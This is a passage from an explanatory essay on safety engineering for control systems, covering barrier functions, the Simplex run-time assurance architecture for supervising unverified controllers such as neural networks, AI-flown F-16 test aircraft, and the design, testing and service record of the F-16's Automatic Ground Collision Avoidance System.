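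The guarantee also depends on checking the inequality against the right limits. If the real brakes are weaker than the filter assumes, as with the car on ice, the guarantee does not hold.

Kim also describes a common mismatch between theory and experiment. An author states a theorem for general systems, uses the distance to an obstacle as the barrier, and then tests it on a robot modelled as if it could set its velocity directly. The modelled robot has no momentum and can avoid any stationary obstacle by commanding zero velocity, so the test gives no evidence about a car. Even a system that has passed a million trials may fail the next one if nobody has proved that the set is invariant.

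Ames and colleagues, who founded the method, addressed the problem of limited braking in their 2016 paper. They first designed a cruise control whose barrier kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, with no limit on braking. At the edge of that set, a car doing 18 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s would have to brake at about 4.4 m/s², which exceeds their comfort limit of a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s². They then derived a second barrier from the braking limit and proved it valid, and the simulated car began braking earlier. They did the same for lane keeping, with a sideways version of the stopping-distance formula. They described the general case, with bounded control and arbitrary dynamics, as an open problem.

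Several methods now cover parts of that general case. For small systems, engineers can calculate the viability kernel or search for a polynomial *h* with the braking limit included in the search. They can also restrict the claim to a range of speeds, as with the 30 m/s cap. Or they can build *h* from an evasive manoeuvre that the machine can perform, setting *h* to the smallest margin from failure during the manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues show that this gives a valid barrier under mild conditions, though a poorly chosen manoeuvre gives a small safe set.

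An unproved candidate can still prevent crashes. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, Kim found that rewards based on a barrier condition improved the robot's behaviour without making it provably safe. That is a reason to use candidates, but the evidence for them comes from testing, as it does for any other tested controller. Kim's criticism therefore applies to the claims of proof, not to the theorem. He mainly recommends stating the set and the range of conditions, labelling unproved functions as candidates, and checking the inequality against the real control limits.

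A valid barrier does not guarantee that variables left out of its constraint stay bounded. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, 2025) shows that a filter can enforce its constraint perfectly while other variables in the system grow without limit.

### The unsafe set comes from outside the proof

Every method described here requires someone to specify the unsafe set first. The lane-keeping barrier lets the car drift up to 0.9 m from the centre of the lane, because US lanes are 12 feet wide and a typical car is about 6. The same proof would work with a limit of 2 m, even though much of the car could then be in the next lane.

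*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the user describes the desired driving in ordinary words and a language model translates the description into a safe set. The controller then keeps the expected probability of staying in that set above a chosen threshold. The language model can revise the set after further instructions and driving data, so the user has a chance to correct mistakes, but the certificate does not check whether the set is correct.

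Every check can pass even when the set is wrong. If an engineer enters the wall's position as 5 m too far away, the three conditions still hold and a solver confirms them, but the car can reach the real wall at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

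## Simplex and the rule that a trusted fallback must still work

A filter built on a barrier function needs a proof that some command within the machine's limits will always keep it safe, and Kim found that many papers omit this proof. The **Simplex architecture** makes the proof easier because engineers choose the fallback in advance. They build one simple controller that they trust, then let any other controller run the machine as long as the trusted one could still take over and keep it safe.

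### Origins in industrial software

Simplex began as a way to upgrade control software safely. By the 1990s, companies were building control systems from commercial components, whose vendors kept releasing new versions with new bugs. Without the upgrades, a company's system would become outdated, but installing them risked a failure in a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design that tolerates such bugs. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies it to a machine used in semiconductor manufacturing, where operators could introduce a new controller without stopping the process.

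Lui Sha later described the idea more generally in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Simplex is now one form of run time assurance, which means checking a controller's commands during operation and overriding them when needed.

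### One control cycle

Hobbs and colleagues divide a Simplex system into the machine itself and four parts that control it:

- The **primary controller** normally runs the machine. It can be a person, a complex program or a neural network, and nobody has to have verified it.
- The **backup controller** computes a safe command.
- The **monitor** checks whether the backup could still rescue the machine if the primary controller had its way.
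- The **switch** sends one of the two commands to the machine.

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 m/s, 80 m from a wall, and can brake at 6 m/s². A faulty driving program keeps issuing commands to accelerate at 3 m/s², and the system makes a new decision every tenth of a second.

The monitor predicts that the requested command would leave the car 77.0 m from the wall at 30.3 m/s. Stopping from there would take 76.5 m, so the switch lets the command through. In the next cycle, the same request would leave the car 73.9 m from the wall at 30.6 m/s, and stopping from there would take 78.0 m, so the switch rejects the request and brakes fully. The car ends the cycle 74.0 m from the wall at 29.7 m/s and needs 73.5 m to stop.

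The monitor has to test the state that the command leads to. If it had tested only the car's present state, it would have accepted the second request too, because the car could still stop in time at that moment, though not a tenth of a second later.

### A region computed in advance

An **explicit** switching condition uses a safe region that engineers work out beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight whose position *x*₁ and velocity *x*₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. The backup controller produces an acceleration of −*x*₁ − *x*₂, which acts like a spring and a damper and brings the weight to rest at the centre. They use this function to define the region:

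*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂²

Under the backup controller, *V* changes at the rate −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², so it falls until the weight comes to rest. A function that falls in this way is a **Lyapunov function**. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square. The weight cannot leave this ellipse under the backup controller, because *V* would have to rise. The monitor calculates *h* = 1 − *V*, and the backup engages when *h* falls to a small positive threshold.

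This check takes only a few multiplications, but the ellipse leaves out some safe states. A weight at rest at *x*₁ = 0.95 would return to the centre without breaking either limit. But *V* is 1.08 there, so the switch stops the primary controller from moving the weight there. Like barrier certificates, such regions are hard to find for machines with many variables, and the ones engineers find may be much smaller than necessary.

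### A manoeuvre simulated on the spot

An **implicit** condition lets the monitor check commands without a map of the safe region. In each cycle, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state that the requested command would produce. It accepts the command if the whole simulated manoeuvre stays within the constraints and ends in a **backup set**, a small set of states in which the machine can remain indefinitely.

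The car's backup set is standing still short of the wall, so a five-second simulation of braking from 30 m/s is enough to show that braking will keep it from ever hitting the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so engineers use a loiter circle that it can fly repeatedly. For a spacecraft inspecting another, Hobbs and colleagues use orbits that carry it around its target without thrust, which matters because their constraints also forbid running out of fuel.

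The implicit method moves computation from the design stage to the vehicle's computer. It works well in new surroundings because the monitor can test the same manoeuvre against a new obstacle, whereas engineers would have to recalculate an explicit region. They can also combine the two methods by computing a larger backup set in advance, so that the simulated manoeuvre can be shorter.

Shorter manoeuvres are easier to predict. If the car's brakes are 5% weaker than the model assumes, the simulation underestimates the stopping distance by 0.4 m at 10 m/s but by 3.9 m at 30 m/s. An explicit region based on the same wrong figure would also be wrong, so both methods need a buffer. A simulation also checks only separate moments. With ten steps a second, a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m between checks and could pass through a thin barrier unnoticed. Smaller steps reduce this risk but require more computing.

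In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested an implicit check on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out experimental controllers. Their model has eight variables, too many for a reachability grid. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits, but the system kept the aircraft above 18,700 feet, below 22,700 feet and outside a boundary around restricted airspace.

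The system let the load on the pilot exceed the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The system was also cautious and began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor.

### When to hand control back

After the backup takes over, the switch needs a rule for when to return control to the primary controller. An **unlatched** switch returns control as soon as the test passes again. A **latched** switch keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a fixed delay or a manual reset.

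An unlatched switch can alternate rapidly between controllers, which engineers call chatter. If a pilot keeps pushing towards an altitude floor, the backup pulls up, the test passes, and the pilot's next push triggers the backup again. This is safe in the model, because every command the switch accepts leaves the backup able to work. But it wears out machinery and jolts passengers, and frequent reversals may expose control delays that the model omits. A latch prevents chatter but leaves the operator without control for longer.

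Singletary and colleagues tried to avoid abrupt switching by mixing the two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin during the simulated backup manoeuvre, and the designer chooses the positive constant *β*. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to one at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. The aircraft still bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Taking more control from the pilot near the limit would have reduced the bobbing, but the team prioritised keeping the pilot in partial control.

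### The main controller drops out of the proof

A Simplex proof uses a constraint set, a model of the machine, a backup controller and a set of states where the backup can end. It doesn't use the primary controller, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody can explain, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

That is attractive in aviation, where developers must show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. They trace code back to requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why both methods fail for neural networks. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and tests can too easily exercise all of the code without revealing unintended behaviour.

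The backup can be opaque too, if the monitor checks each recovery maneuver it proposes. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that store the last maneuver to pass the check. If the backup fails to find a new one, the machine follows the stored maneuver to the backup set. The monitor and the model it uses must still be verified.

The primary controller's quality still matters, and Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance should add to confidence in it, not replace that confidence.

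### A taxiing network trained in the wrong light

The Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach on an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Fremont and colleagues (2020) used an automated search in a flight simulator to find conditions in which the aircraft strayed well away from the line.

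*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a version of Simplex with a recovery system. The safety limit requires the aircraft to stay on the runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimate its position independently, using GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors. The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence, then orders the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

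The engineers deliberately used a badly trained network that had seen only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft within its limits. They repeated the test at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images, and the monitor intervened again. These demonstrations show that the recovery system can contain a bad network, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

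A later project applied the idea to avoiding other aircraft. A neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route, and a selector chooses between them after predicting where each would lead and where the other aircraft will go. The team's tests again included a deliberately defective network. Separately, Cofer and two colleagues analysed Boeing's collision-avoidance network with a tool that can prove properties of neural networks. They found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance, which is the sort of fault a selector is meant to catch.

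### Which limits bound the AI-flown F-16s

AI agents have also flown the X-62A, protected by an older system than the one Singletary and colleagues tested. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force Test Pilot School left the trips unchanged when it installed machine-learning software in 2022. The limits define a smaller operating region than an ordinary F-16's, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of an AI wingman.

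With these limits in place, AI agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a limit trips and the fallback takes over, things still seem to be going wrong at first, then slowly improve.

The agents took on harder tasks in the 2026 flights. In April, an agent using live infrared data intercepted another aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A parallel campaign tested improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its user, according to Aerospace Testing International. In another project, the aircraft practised evading missiles at the edge of its flight envelope. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI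 on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes the project's new monitoring algorithms, which compare the agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation.

In July 2026, under a programme called VENOM, an AI agent flew an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. DARPA (2026) says the pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged. Its announcement mentions no flight limits for the agent and no automatic recovery. The only fallback it describes is the pilot, who monitors the agent throughout the flight. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) also reports this monitoring. A watchful pilot may be a very good fallback, but the evidence for that has to come from training and flight tests. The X-62A's 200 limits are evidence about VENOM only if the VENOM aircraft have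 them too.

### A standard for drones

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the Simplex design into a standard practice for drones, F3269, first published in 2017. It describes how to place monitors and recovery functions around a "complex function", which may be a neural network. According to Cofer's 2020 presentation, the goal is to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration that a drone built this way can receive a new complex function without recertification of the whole vehicle. A second version also allows designs that correct commands without switching controllers.

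### From avoiding crashes to finishing missions

A car can drive safely to the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They then introduced faults into its high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint.

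Each system faced 108 simulated runs:

| System | Runs in which the car completed its mission | Runs in which the system detected a mission fault |
|---|---|---|
| No run time assurance | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor checking the mission's present state | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor predicting the mission's future | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex system worked as specified, because its constraints covered collisions and road edges and the faulty commands violated neither. The monitor in the third row often detected trouble only when it was too late to complete the mission.

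The predictive monitor works differently from Simplex. It simulates the planner's command for a limited time and rejects it if the predicted motion violates a driving or mission constraint. It does not simulate the fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The fallback is not guaranteed to get the car to the next checkpoint, which may be one reason 27% of missions still failed. A full Simplex guarantee for missions would need a trusted backup that can complete the mission from any accepted state, which is much harder to provide than a backup that can stop the car.

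### When the monitor or the fallback fails

A correct switching rule can still fail if its inputs are wrong. If a car's distance sensor freezes at 100 m as the car approaches a wall, the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room until the car crashes. Hobbs and colleagues recommend separate checks for missing signals and implausible values, so that the system can recognise stale data. The three independent position estimates in the taxiing system serve a similar purpose.

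The machine can also change in ways that the model doesn't cover. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how uncertain the system's behaviour has become. The switch can then engage a more robust backup in response to that uncertainty, as well as when the machine nears the edge of its safe region. This lets the design handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

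Shared hardware is another weakness, because a crash in the primary controller's software can also stop the monitor. In NASA drone tests described by Ancel and colleagues (2024), the assurance function runs independently of the unverified autopilot. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) extends Simplex to the design of the hardware and software together.

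The monitor must also be simpler to verify than the controller it supervises, or the design gains nothing. Cofer asks whether engineers can always achieve this for neural networks. It is easy when the monitor checks an altitude limit but harder when it must interpret a camera image, the task that led engineers to use a network.

Even a fallback that works as designed can cause harm. An aircraft that halts on a runway is in the way of other traffic, so the taxiing project required the system to minimise unnecessary stops. Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone that is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. If separate systems handle the two dangers, the drone may climb first and cross the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

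A fallback can also expose the car to a danger that the constraints leave out. If the constraints cover only a collision with a wall ahead, a car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway has reached its backup set, even if a lorry is coming up behind it.

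## The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe what happened on the way down:

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
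| 12,500 ft | The instructor, watching from another F-16, radios the student to recover |
| Just above 11,000 ft | A recorded voice in the cockpit warns "altitude, altitude" |
| 11,000 ft | The instructor repeats the call more urgently |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor shouts the call a third time, and the automatic system takes over at about the same moment |
| About 8,000 ft | The recorded voice changes to "pull up" |

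The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of the dive, it would have covered that distance in about three seconds.

The warnings and the radio calls could only work if the pilot was conscious. The US Air Force had started putting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s less than two years earlier. The system rolled the aircraft level and pulled up without the pilot's input. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the primary controller and this maneuver is the backup, which the system keeps simulating.

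### From the map to the pull-up

Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system over about three decades. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works.

The system first uses GPS and other navigation data to locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of terrain heights. A version from the mid-1980s used a radar altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. The map, added in 1992, lets the system examine terrain several miles away in any direction.

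Next, the system selects the relevant part of the map. In straight flight it scans a fan-shaped area that widens ahead of the aircraft. In a turn the fan extends into the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction.

The system then compresses this area into a two-dimensional profile. It divides the area into strips at right angles to the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip. If a strip contains heights of 900, 1,400 and 1,100 feet, the profile records 1,400 feet at that distance. The profile is a short list of heights, which a computer can quickly compare with a flight path.

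This compression discards all information about left and right. The profile is never lower than the mapped terrain in the scanned area, so the error is on the safe side. But the system treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it were straight ahead. If the fan is too wide, the aircraft will pull up for mountains it would have flown past, and if it is too narrow, the system may miss a mountain in its path.

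The system predicts a single recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current flight condition: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g. It does not search for the best escape. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) explains that an F-16 climbs so well that going over an obstacle is nearly always good enough. At low speeds the wings cannot produce 5 g, so the prediction uses whatever is available, down to 2 g.

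A simplified calculation shows why this adjustment matters. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle *γ* with constant speed *V*, and pulls *n* g with its wings level. Its path bends upwards at *g*(*n* − cos *γ*)/*V* radians per second, while it loses height at *V* sin *γ*. Adding up the loss until the path is level gives:

height lost = (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

At 800 feet per second (about 474 knots) in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 1,400 feet of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. If it must first spend one second rolling level, it loses another 570 feet, so over flat ground it must start its recovery at least 1,970 feet or so above the surface. At half that speed and with only 2 g available, the pull-up alone takes about 1,280 feet. A system that assumed 5 g would calculate 350 feet and start the recovery far too late.

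Finally, the system adds a safety buffer to the terrain profile and compares the predicted path with it. If any part of the path touches the buffered profile, the system requests a recovery. The flight control coupler then commands the roll and the pull-up, and the pilot regains control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain.

The coupler can override the pilot, so a fault in it could cause a crash. It therefore runs on redundant, flight-critical hardware and must meet the corresponding test standards. The map and the path prediction can run on ordinary avionics computers, as long as separate integrity monitors check that they are working correctly before the coupler acts.

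### Why preventing collisions came third

Griffin and colleagues list three top-level requirements, from which the developers derived all the others:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The order is strict. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system stays inactive.

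Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because of how earlier systems failed. Those systems only warned the pilot. A warning has to leave time for the pilot to notice it, decide what to do and pull up, so it often sounds when an attentive pilot already has the situation under control. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identify these excessive warnings as the technology's main limitation, because pilots quickly learn to ignore them. Griffin and colleagues add that pilots missed other warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. According to Suplisson, US fighters' rate of ground collisions had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years, despite better training and several warning systems.

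An automatic system does not need to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until an attentive pilot would already have acted. But unlike a warning, it can pull 5 g at the wrong moment. Pilots who find it a nuisance may switch it off, and then it cannot prevent any collisions. Ranking "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" therefore probably prevents more collisions than the opposite order would.

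The ranking alone does not determine a design. A system that never activates satisfies the first two requirements perfectly. The developers also had to decide how reliable the data must be and how late the system should act, and they expressed these decisions as more specific rules:

| Rule | Main requirement it serves |
|---|---|
| Do not activate if the integrity monitors find a fault | Do no harm |
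| Do not activate during aerial refuelling | Do no harm |
| Do not activate during landing | Do not interfere |
| Do not activate while an attentive pilot would still be waiting to pull up | Do not interfere |
| Pull up when the predicted path touches the buffered terrain | Prevent collisions |

Most of these rules are easy to justify. A sudden 5 g pull next to a tanker could cause a midair collision, and every landing is a deliberate descent to the ground. The fourth rule was harder to apply because nobody knew how long an attentive pilot would wait.

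### Measuring how late pilots pull up

The developers determined this through flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California between January and October 1997. They used a measure called **time available**, the time left before the standard recovery would no longer clear the terrain. When it reaches zero, the pull-up has to start immediately.

Suplisson describes how several test pilots dived towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery when they felt comfortable recovering. The recovery was the same roll and 5 g pull every time, so differences in flying technique did not affect the results. The pilots repeated each dive at lower and lower altitudes as long as they had been comfortable with the previous run, and rated their anxiety after each recovery.

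In the ratings, the dividing line was 1.5 seconds of time available. If the system intervened earlier, pilots might see the recovery as a **nuisance activation**, meaning one that a competent, attentive operator would judge unneeded or too early. With less than 1.5 seconds left, an attentive pilot would already want to pull up hard. The developers made 1.5 seconds the design limit, so the system activates only when less time than that remains.

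Physics determines the zero point, which depends on speed, dive angle and available g. The 1.5-second figure comes from test pilots in F-16s, who may be comfortable closer to the ground than other pilots. Suplisson warns that the figure cannot be applied to large aircraft, which would need their own flight tests.

These two limits leave the system a narrow window. In the 45-degree dive at 800 feet per second, the aircraft loses about 850 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the system should act between roughly 2,820 and 1,970 feet above flat ground. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, the window is only about 105 feet high, and a 100-foot error in the terrain map would use up nearly all of it. A larger buffer would protect against such errors but would make the system intervene while pilots still felt comfortable.

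### Pilot control and trust

Pilots can choose between two modes of the system or turn it off. This gives the developers a strong reason to avoid nuisance activations, because pilots must be willing to leave the system on for every flight.

Test pilots trusted the system partly because it avoided nuisances and partly because the automatic pull-up resembles what a pilot would do in the same situation, which makes it easy to understand and predict. Training also let pilots see the system work. During development, over 40 evaluation pilots flew the experimental F-16, which made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries. In 1995 the system prevented the loss of that aircraft.

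Pilots approved of the system, and a joint programme with Sweden demonstrated it on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the necessary hardware upgrades cost too much for it to enter service. In 2001, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16, which did not have the system, flew into the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who later commanded the squadron that tested the system, told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

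Two developments made the system affordable. Between 2000 and 2005 the Air Force upgraded its F-16s for other reasons, which left many of them able to run the system without new hardware. In 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, ordered the armed forces to halve their accidents. A 2006 business case estimated that automatic ground collision avoidance would save 65 pilots and 100 aircraft, worth a total of $4.8 billion for the aircraft alone, across four types of fighter by 2035. The programme that prepared the system for service cost about $26 million, according to Suplisson.

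### What was proved and what was tested

The rule for starting a recovery is exact because the predicted path either touches the buffered profile or does not. A computer can evaluate the rule, and an inspector could check from flight data whether the system followed it. "Do no harm" and "do not interfere" are in ordinary English, so the developers had to turn them into integrity checks, a list of situations in which the system stays inactive, and the 1.5-second limit. No equation shows that these cover everything a pilot would call harm or interference.

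It is possible to prove a conditional statement about the system. Suppose that:

- the buffered map is never lower than the real ground
- the scan covers everywhere that the aircraft could fly during a recovery
- the real recovery never departs from the predicted one by more than the buffer allows

The aircraft will then miss the ground if its recovery path is clear at one check and it begins the recovery as soon as the path touches the buffered profile, provided that the buffer also covers the aircraft's movement between checks. The same argument supports the implicit Simplex condition.

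The difficult part is showing that the assumptions hold for real maps, sensors and aircraft, and the developers relied on testing to do this. Griffin and colleagues report that flight tests showed the system could prevent every past type of F-16 ground collision in which the landing gear was up. Suplisson reports that the later test programme found excellent protection and no nuisance activations. These results are strong, but they come from a finite number of flights.

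The requirements also rule out an unconditional guarantee. Because the system must stay inactive when its data are unreliable, it will sometimes let an aircraft crash without violating its specification. "Formally specified" therefore fairly describes the rule for starting a recovery, but not the whole system, which has precise engineering requirements that pilots and test engineers helped set.

### The record in service

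The Air Force had the system on all its operational Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s, the versions with digital flight controls, by December 2014. It reached the F-35 in 2019. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. (Some F-16s have two seats.)

The results are broadly in line with the forecast in the 2006 business case, which was that the system would save 17 F-16s and 11 pilots between 2011 and 2025. Each "save" is partly a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. There is little doubt about the 2016 case, because the pilot had lost consciousness and had not responded to two radio calls. In other cases, a conscious pilot might have pulled up in the last second.

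AFRL also says that ground collisions account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of them, which implies that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98% is an estimate, and counting saves is not enough to confirm it. Measuring the failure rate in service would also require data on how often the system should have acted but did not, and how often it acted unnecessarily.

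The estimate also depends on which crashes count. The developers created their own category, "Auto GCAS-preventable", for crashes in which a fully functioning aircraft with its landing gear up hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted, fixated on a target or incapacitated. This excludes engine failures, crashes on landing and collisions with other aircraft, which the system cannot detect because it has only a terrain map. Griffin and colleagues say collisions with other aircraft make up about a quarter of the F-16's operational flight accidents.

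### More escape routes for heavier aircraft

The single pull-up suits fighters but works badly for transports, tankers and bombers. An aircraft at 220 knots that can climb at only 10 degrees must begin climbing more than three miles away to clear a mountain that rises 3,000 feet above it. With a 60-degree bank, it could turn away within about 2,500 feet. A system limited to climbing would therefore intervene miles before the pilot needed to act.

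Researchers therefore developed versions with several escape routes. The system continually predicts all of them and intervenes only when every route is blocked. It then takes the route with the longest time until impact. Adding a route can only enlarge the set of states from which the system can rescue the aircraft, so the system can wait longer before intervening.

In *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, Trombetta (2016) tested versions of the system with three and five escape routes on a Learjet against simulated terrain. He compared the chosen routes with mathematically optimal ones, which took too long to calculate in flight. Three routes gave acceptable protection, provided each included a climb. He also recommended that the system keep checking the terrain during the escape, because the aircraft did not always hold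 the planned flight path angle.

Three years later, *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) tested an improved version with five routes, a more detailed model of the aircraft and a 200-foot terrain buffer. The aircraft strayed further from its predicted 30-second paths than the test criteria allowed. Even so, when the system updated its predictions 12.5 times a second, the aircraft cleared the terrain in every test case, and the system showed no tendency towards nuisance activations.

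The prediction errors matter more for heavy aircraft than for fighters. Heavy aircraft climb and turn slowly, so the forecast must be longer and errors have more time to grow. Frequent updates help before the escape begins, but once every route is blocked, the chosen one must still clear the terrain. Success in a limited set of tests is encouraging but does not show how often the buffer would be too small across the terrain and weather a transport might encounter.

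Money and crew size have also slowed adoption. Suplisson notes that heavy aircraft carry at least two pilots, so people tend to assume one of them will notice the danger. Crews still fly into the ground, usually when they are very busy, but nobody had made a business case for heavy aircraft like the one for fighters.

### Protection and nuisance in light aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored research on bringing the technology to general aviation, which includes small private aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) measured protection and nuisance separately, using software NASA had adapted for light aircraft.

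The software was connected to a recovery autopilot and tested in simulations of over 60,000 combinations of flight conditions and terrain. The system prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. The remaining 1.5% is around 900 simulated crashes, but this does not predict the crash rate in service, where most flights never come close to needing a rescue.

To measure nuisance activations, researchers used more than 3,000 hours of recorded position data from over 8,000 real flights to calculate when the system would have intervened. It would have activated unnecessarily at least once on more than 30% of flights, mostly around airports. Some of these activations would have occurred while pilots practised emergency landings, or touched down and took off again without stopping. The software is designed to suppress activations near runways, but it sometimes failed to do so. Errors in the recorded altitudes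 caused some of the false activations, so the true rate may be lower.

In a smaller study, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report a much more favourable result, with low nuisance over 53 test flights totalling 61.3 hours, including flights at low level and around airports. If 30% of those flights had contained an unneeded activation, there would have been about 16, which is unlikely to count as low. The difference could come from the software version, the altitude errors or the kind of flying. Test crews follow a plan, whereas the 8,000 recorded flights included whatever ordinary pilots were doing.

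Under the F-16's ranking, the version that Hook and colleagues tested would probably not enter service, even with 98.5% protection. They call its protection exceptional but conclude that it needs further tuning to reduce nuisance. That may be difficult, because an aircraft's position and speed do not show whether a descent towards a field is a mistake or a practice landing. On the F-16, the position of the landing gear helps to distinguish similar cases, but on many light aircraft the landing gear always stays down.

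### The Navy, Israel and Taiwan

Other air forces have adopted the system much more slowly than its record might suggest. The US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler jets already had a terrain warning system. In 2018, after a congressional committee pressed for automatic recovery, the Navy's programme manager, Captain David Kindley, told Defense Daily that installing it would not be difficult but that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

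The Navy requested $18 million for the work in its 2026 budget. It said the system could have prevented several fatal crashes over the previous two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week reports that the Navy moved ahead with installation in 2026. The Navy is building on its own warning system and flight computers, not simply copying the Air Force's software. A related system for the older Hornet has already passed its tests. In *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, Briggs (2026) describes a test over the California desert in which the system took control seconds before a simulated collision and pulled the jet to a safe altitude.

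In December 2026, Israel also decided to buy the system for its F-16s. Lockheed Martin will supply it under a deal worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

Taiwan chose the system in 2019 but is still waiting for it. Its older F-16s have analogue flight control computers, which have no software to modify. Griffin and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 1,400 F-16s worldwide had this problem. Redesigning the analogue circuits would have meant repeating a lot of safety testing, and replacing the whole computer would have cost too much. Instead, they put digital processors into spare slots in the existing computer. The processors add the recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these signals reach the unchanged analogue circuits.

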